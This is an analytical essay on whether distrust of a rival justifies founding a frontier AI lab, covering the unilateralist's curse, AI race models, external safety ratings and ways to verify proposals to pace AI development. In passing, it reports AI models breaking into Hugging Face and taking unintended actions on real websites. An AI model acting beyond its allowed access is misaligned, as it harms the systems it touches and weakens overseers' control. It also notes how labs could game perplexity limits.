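Even if everything Amodei has said about Altman is true, it doesn't follow that Amodei should have started a lab. Distrust of a rival is only one of the five steps in the founding argument. The argument also requires that the founders be trustworthy and that another lab at the frontier do more good than harm.

### Evidence against a rival and evidence for oneself

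If four labs each claim to be the most trustworthy, at most one is right, so someone who knew nothing else about them should give each claim no more than a 25% chance of being true. Several of the labs could be right if each claimed only to be more trustworthy than one named rival.

Proof that a rival is dishonest may count slightly against critics who start a competing lab. OpenAI's founders also said that the leading developer couldn't be trusted, and offered their own good intentions and a charity as the alternative. The stronger the evidence that OpenAI broke its promises, the more reason there is to doubt the next founders who tell a similar story.

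Anthropic's founders could answer that they learned from OpenAI's mistakes, and that people who give up senior jobs over a company's conduct probably care about conduct. Both answers are reasonable, but supporting them requires evidence about Anthropic's founders, not about Altman.

### What a founding story is worth as evidence

A founder's story of leaving a rival out of distrust is only weak evidence that the founder will keep promises, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 30% of people who found AI labs would keep their promises even when doing so hurt their lab. The story is easy to tell and attracts staff and investors, so suppose 90% of the promise-keepers tell it, and 80% of the others do too. Out of 1,000 founders, 270 promise-keepers and 560 others would tell it. Hearing the story should therefore raise the estimated chance that a founder is a promise-keeper only from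 30% to about 33% (270 out of 830).

Now suppose a founder does something costly, such as turning down a large contract, that 40% of promise-keepers would do but only 10% of the others. Among 1,000 founders, 300 of them promise-keepers, 120 promise-keepers and 70 others would do it, so the estimated chance that this founder is a promise-keeper rises from 30% to about 63%. For a founder who had the same opportunity but didn't make the sacrifice, the estimate falls to about 22%, so he should lose some trust.

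A lab's founding story is good evidence that its founders are trustworthy only if untrustworthy founders would be much less likely to tell it. The story isn't better evidence because it is moving or because employees hear it often.

It is hard to judge a founder's trustworthiness from real acts because we have to guess what an untrustworthy founder would have done. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) reports that OpenAI's board offered Amodei the job of chief executive, or a merger, after it dismissed Altman in November 2023. Dubach considers Amodei's refusal the greatest sacrifice he could have made to show his credibility. But nearly all of OpenAI's staff were threatening to leave, so the job was worth much less than usual, and a merely ambitious founder might have refused it too. Sutskever also remembered the Amodeis being excited about a merger. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms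 is better evidence, because an untrustworthy founder would probably have signed.

### Most people think they are unusually moral

A founder's sincere belief in his own good character is also weak evidence, because almost everyone believes the same of themselves. Tappin and McKay (2016), in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, asked people online to rate from 1 to 7 how well 30 traits described themselves and the average person. The mean rating for being trustworthy was 6.1 for themselves and 4.3 for the average person.

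Some of that gap is reasonable, because people know less about strangers than about themselves and so should score strangers closer to the middle of the scale. Tappin and McKay estimated how large a gap this would justify, based on how closely people's descriptions of themselves resembled one another. Even after this allowance, 90% of the 270 participants in the main analysis rated their own morality too highly compared with other people's. The figure was 81% for traits related to competence, such as being hard-working, and 50% for sociability.

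The study's participants weren't founders, and they compared themselves with an average stranger rather than with someone they had worked with for years. The study also didn't test how honestly anyone behaved. So it can't show that Amodei or Musk is wrong about himself. It does suggest that outsiders should treat a founder's sincere belief that he is the right person to be in charge as weak evidence that he is.

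Tappin and McKay suggest a possible defence of judging others too harshly, which is that trusting a dishonest person may do more harm than distrusting an honest one. If the dishonest person might control AGI, the harm could be enormous, so it may be prudent to distrust Altman somewhat more than the evidence requires. But an outsider could apply the same reasoning to Amodei.

### The unilateralist's curse

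Even honest founders with no bias in their own favour might start too many labs. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider cases where any one of several people can do something that affects everybody. If each acts on her own judgement, the most optimistic person in effect decides for them all. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

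In their model, an initiative has a true value, which is negative if it would do more harm than good. Nobody knows this value. Each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error, and she goes ahead if her estimate is above zero. Suppose that founding another AI lab has a true value of −1 and that the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A lone founder will wrongly go ahead if her error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. If five founders judge independently, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84⁵, or about 42%. So there is a 58% chance that at least one founds the lab, even though all five want only the common good.

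If the five shared their estimates and acted on the average, most of their errors would cancel out, and the chance of wrongly going ahead would fall to about 1%. A majority vote would reduce it to about 3%. Even founders who can't talk to one another can allow for the curse by demanding a larger expected benefit before they act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when four people could each act, and good and bad initiatives are equally likely beforehand, each should go ahead only if her estimate is above 1. This would cut the chance that at least one of the four founds the harmful lab from about 50% to 9%.

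Sharing information helps much less when people make the same mistakes. Anthropic's seven founders had worked at the same company and talked to each other constantly, so their agreement was weaker evidence than seven independent opinions. If five founders' errors had a correlation of 0.5, averaging their estimates would still leave about a 10% chance of wrongly going ahead. The seven also planned their company in a secret Slack channel, which was understandable while they still worked at OpenAI but limited how many people could tell them it was a bad idea. The most useful advice might have come from researchers who had considered starting a lab and decided not to.

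The physicist Joseph Rotblat is an uncomfortable precedent. In 1939 he realized that uranium might make a bomb possible and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on one and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project. By Bostrom and colleagues' account, he had concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated how likely the United States was to use the bomb offensively.

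A founder could fairly object that the model doesn't apply to her, because in the model an initiative is worth the same whoever undertakes it, whereas she believes a careful lab is better than a careless one. But then each founder has to judge her own trustworthiness, which people tend to overrate. If all five founders overestimated the value of their lab by half a unit on average, the chance that at least one would wrongly go ahead would rise from 58% to about 84%.

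A more general objection is that the world owes a great deal to people who ignored their peers. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War even though most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. They reply that people may remember successful mavericks more readily than harmful ones. They also suggest that the vote need not be limited to those able to act. The public might well have supported Ellsberg, but it is less clear that it would have voted for another AI lab in 2021.

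### What another competitor does to a race

The curse is about whether to start a lab, but a new lab also changes how the existing ones behave. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

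How many corners a team cuts depends on its "enmity", *e*, which measures how much it would mind another team's success. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe AI would be as bad as a disaster. When nobody knows how skilled any team is, each team's best response to the others leaves a disaster risk of 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. With *μ* = 1, the risks are:

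| Number of teams | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 60% | 80% |

A lab founded out of distrust may make both problems worse, because it adds a team and gives the teams reasons to fear one another's success. Zarkesh made a similar complaint about Anthropic's hostility to its competitors. The model shows why enmity can be as dangerous as an extra competitor, but it is much simpler than the AI industry, so its percentages are not forecasts.

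Extra teams can, however, make the race slightly safer if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With enmity at 0.5 and *μ* = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that risk can rise when teams know more about their own and each other's skill. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, there is no risk if neither team knows anyone's skill, a 33% risk if each knows its own, and a 42% risk if both know both. A leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. Sharing information among potential founders can still help, because they would be sharing their views on whether to race, not on who was winning.

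The model's main weakness as a test of the founding argument is that all the teams have the same values, so none is more conscientious than the others. Nor can any team publish a safety method that its rivals then use. The model therefore shows the harm of adding an ordinary competitor, whereas founders of breakaway labs say theirs will be better than an ordinary competitor.

### The case for building anyway

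The defence of founding a lab is that if powerful AI is coming anyway, a scrupulous researcher who stays away doesn't prevent it. Someone with fewer scruples takes her place, and if everyone like her stays away, only people who aren't worried will build the technology. The unilateralist's curse is also less relevant once other companies have started building frontier AI. Frontier labs already existed by 2021, so deciding not to found another couldn't keep the world free of them.

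A careful lab could also do things that are hard to do from outside. It could study dangers that appear only in the most capable models, which rivals may not let outsiders examine. It could show that a precaution is affordable, making it harder for competitors to tell lawmakers it is impossible. And when its chief executive asks for regulation that would cost the company money, lawmakers may take him more seriously than they would a campaigner.

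Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes this case for Anthropic. He argues that the danger of AI depends on the choices of the people who build and govern it, and that a lab that chooses well can reduce the danger from the whole industry. One way is through recruitment. Whenever someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice there, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says a leading lab has more influence of this kind, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

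In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that refusing to build AI also has downsides, since people would lose its benefits or authoritarian governments would get it first. This argument strengthens the defence because it doesn't depend on Altman's character. Someone who thought Altman completely honest could still want another careful American lab, for example to study medicine or to stay ahead of China.

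### Facts that would decide between them

Another set of invented numbers illustrates where the two sides disagree. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% without the new lab. Suppose also that the new lab has a 25% chance of building the decisive system, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe would be only 10% because the lab is careful.

- If the other labs carry on as before, the overall risk falls to 17.5%.
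- If they hurry because of the newcomer, and their risk rises to 24%, the overall risk is 20.5%, and founding the lab was a mistake.
- If they learn from the newcomer, and their risk falls to 18%, the overall risk is 16%.

So a lab can be as careful as its founders promised and still make the world more dangerous. If it probably won't build the decisive system itself, its effect on its rivals matters more than its own conduct.

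The rival labs' internal records would show some of that effect, such as whether the newcomer led them to cut testing, raise their budgets or bring forward releases, as OpenAI reportedly did with ChatGPT. They would also show whether the labs adopted a safety practice because Anthropic had, or because a government was about to require it. Amodei's claim about recruitment would be fairly easy to check, since the other companies' recruiters could say which practices candidates mentioned and what their managers did next.

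Dubach suggests comparing how quickly safety practices and capabilities spread between labs. In May 2026 he thought capabilities were spreading faster. The comparison is useful if it counts only practices that require the adopting lab to give something up, since publishing a policy is easy. But it wouldn't show whether Anthropic was responsible, because both might have spread just as fast without it.

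It also matters what the founders would have done otherwise. When Amodei's group left OpenAI, it took some of the people who had opposed the "countries plan" and questioned who was getting access to GPT-3. If those people could still have restrained Altman, their departure made OpenAI more dangerous, and Anthropic had to do enough good to make up for it. If he had already stopped listening to them, their departure made little difference to OpenAI. The emails and chat logs from 2020 are better evidence of whether he was still listening than anything Anthropic has done since.

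Good intentions could halve the risk, as in the example, only if careful developers know how to make a very capable system safer. If nobody knows how, the new lab's risk might also be 20%, and only its influence on rivals could justify starting it.

### Outside safety ratings

Outsiders don't have to rely on any founder's account of himself, because some now compare the labs directly. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The grades for the three largest labs and xAI were:

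| Lab | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F | F |

The grades support Anthropic's claim to be more careful than OpenAI, though the gap is small, and they count heavily against Musk's claim for xAI. OpenAI also scored a little higher than Google DeepMind, the lab OpenAI's founders distrusted. But Anthropic earned only a D+ for its readiness to prevent a catastrophe, the danger its founders cited most, so the panel plainly didn't think being the best of the nine was good enough.

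The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause, and they advised Anthropic to restore its promise. They also criticized Anthropic's military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians. They told OpenAI to stop letting its leaders override its Safety Advisory Group. They couldn't tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

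The index has limits. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the dangers of AI and keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. The panel worked from public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, so a lab that publishes a lot may score better than an equally careful lab that publishes less. The index covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face and before Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. The panel didn't grade Safe Superintelligence.

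Other organizations test the models directly. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, reports that safeguards against misuse held on an Anthropic and an OpenAI model but were broken with few resources on a Google and an xAI one. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A company can't get a good result on such tests just by claiming to be safe. But the tests measure how well a finished product resists misuse, and a lab that does well on them could still train a model it can't control.

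### What the pacing proposals would let a rival check

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed ways to slow AI development. Labs that distrust each other will keep to such a plan only if each can tell whether the others are cheating. According to Scientific American, Anthropic has acknowledged that a pause would need a credible way to show that the leading labs had slowed.

Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's perplexity figures on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The figures, which Zarkesh called an olive branch, measure how badly the company's models predict text after the first stage of training. Pachocki proposed that labs agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and cross each one only after reaching some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

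Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the measure had improved about seven times as fast since early 2026 as in the previous four years. This is a worrying fact about OpenAI's progress that its rivals could not have learned from a statement of values. But OpenAI tested its models on a private sample of its own code, so rivals can't repeat the measurement. They also have to trust that OpenAI included its best models.

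In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Kaplan (2026) called Pachocki's article "a valuable contribution" and released Anthropic's own curve in return. This partly answers Zarkesh's complaint that Anthropic had been dismissive of OpenAI's gesture. Kaplan also warned that the measure has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a lab could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable.

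Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think limits on pre-training perplexity would be useful but worse than other ways of slowing down, partly because a lab could game them. For example, it could presumably train a very capable model that never used the letter Z, which would make the model bad at predicting ordinary text, so it would look weaker than it was. To verify the limits, an outside body would have to hold a shared set of test documents, run every lab's models on it and inspect how the labs had trained them.

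Anthropic's proposals rely more on inspection. Amodei wants laws that require risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators inside the labs, and that limit how fast AI can help build its successors. Anthropic has voluntarily started working with such evaluators. Amodei said in September that they were needed because, although Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

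Evaluators with nearly the same access as employees could confirm whether a lab has secretly trained a stronger model or ignored its own staff's warnings, which no published graph can show. OpenAI still couldn't look inside Anthropic, but it could rely on the evaluators if they were free to publish what they found and Anthropic couldn't replace them for doing so. If evaluators need the lab's permission to speak, a rival has little more than the lab's word to rely on.

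The two approaches would work better together, because each lab's figures would give the evaluators something definite to check. Without an agreement, though, publishing the figures could simply show each lab how close its competitors are, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model that kind of knowledge makes the race more dangerous.

A joint slowdown is also subject to a version of the unilateralist's curse. If every leading lab has to take part, the lab that thinks least of the plan can block it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the more parties have to agree, the more likely one of them is to refuse wrongly. A national law would remove that veto for labs in that country, but not for labs abroad.

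Amodei still rejects a complete pause, partly because he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. This is the founding argument again, with China as the untrustworthy developer. Lifland (2026) disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks that making AI safe would take many more years of slow progress than America's lead over China allows, so the two countries will probably need an agreement. He would pause American development as soon as possible to show China that America was serious about an agreement, and would resume it slowly, and only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. Amodei also wants to negotiate with China, but would keep building in the meantime.
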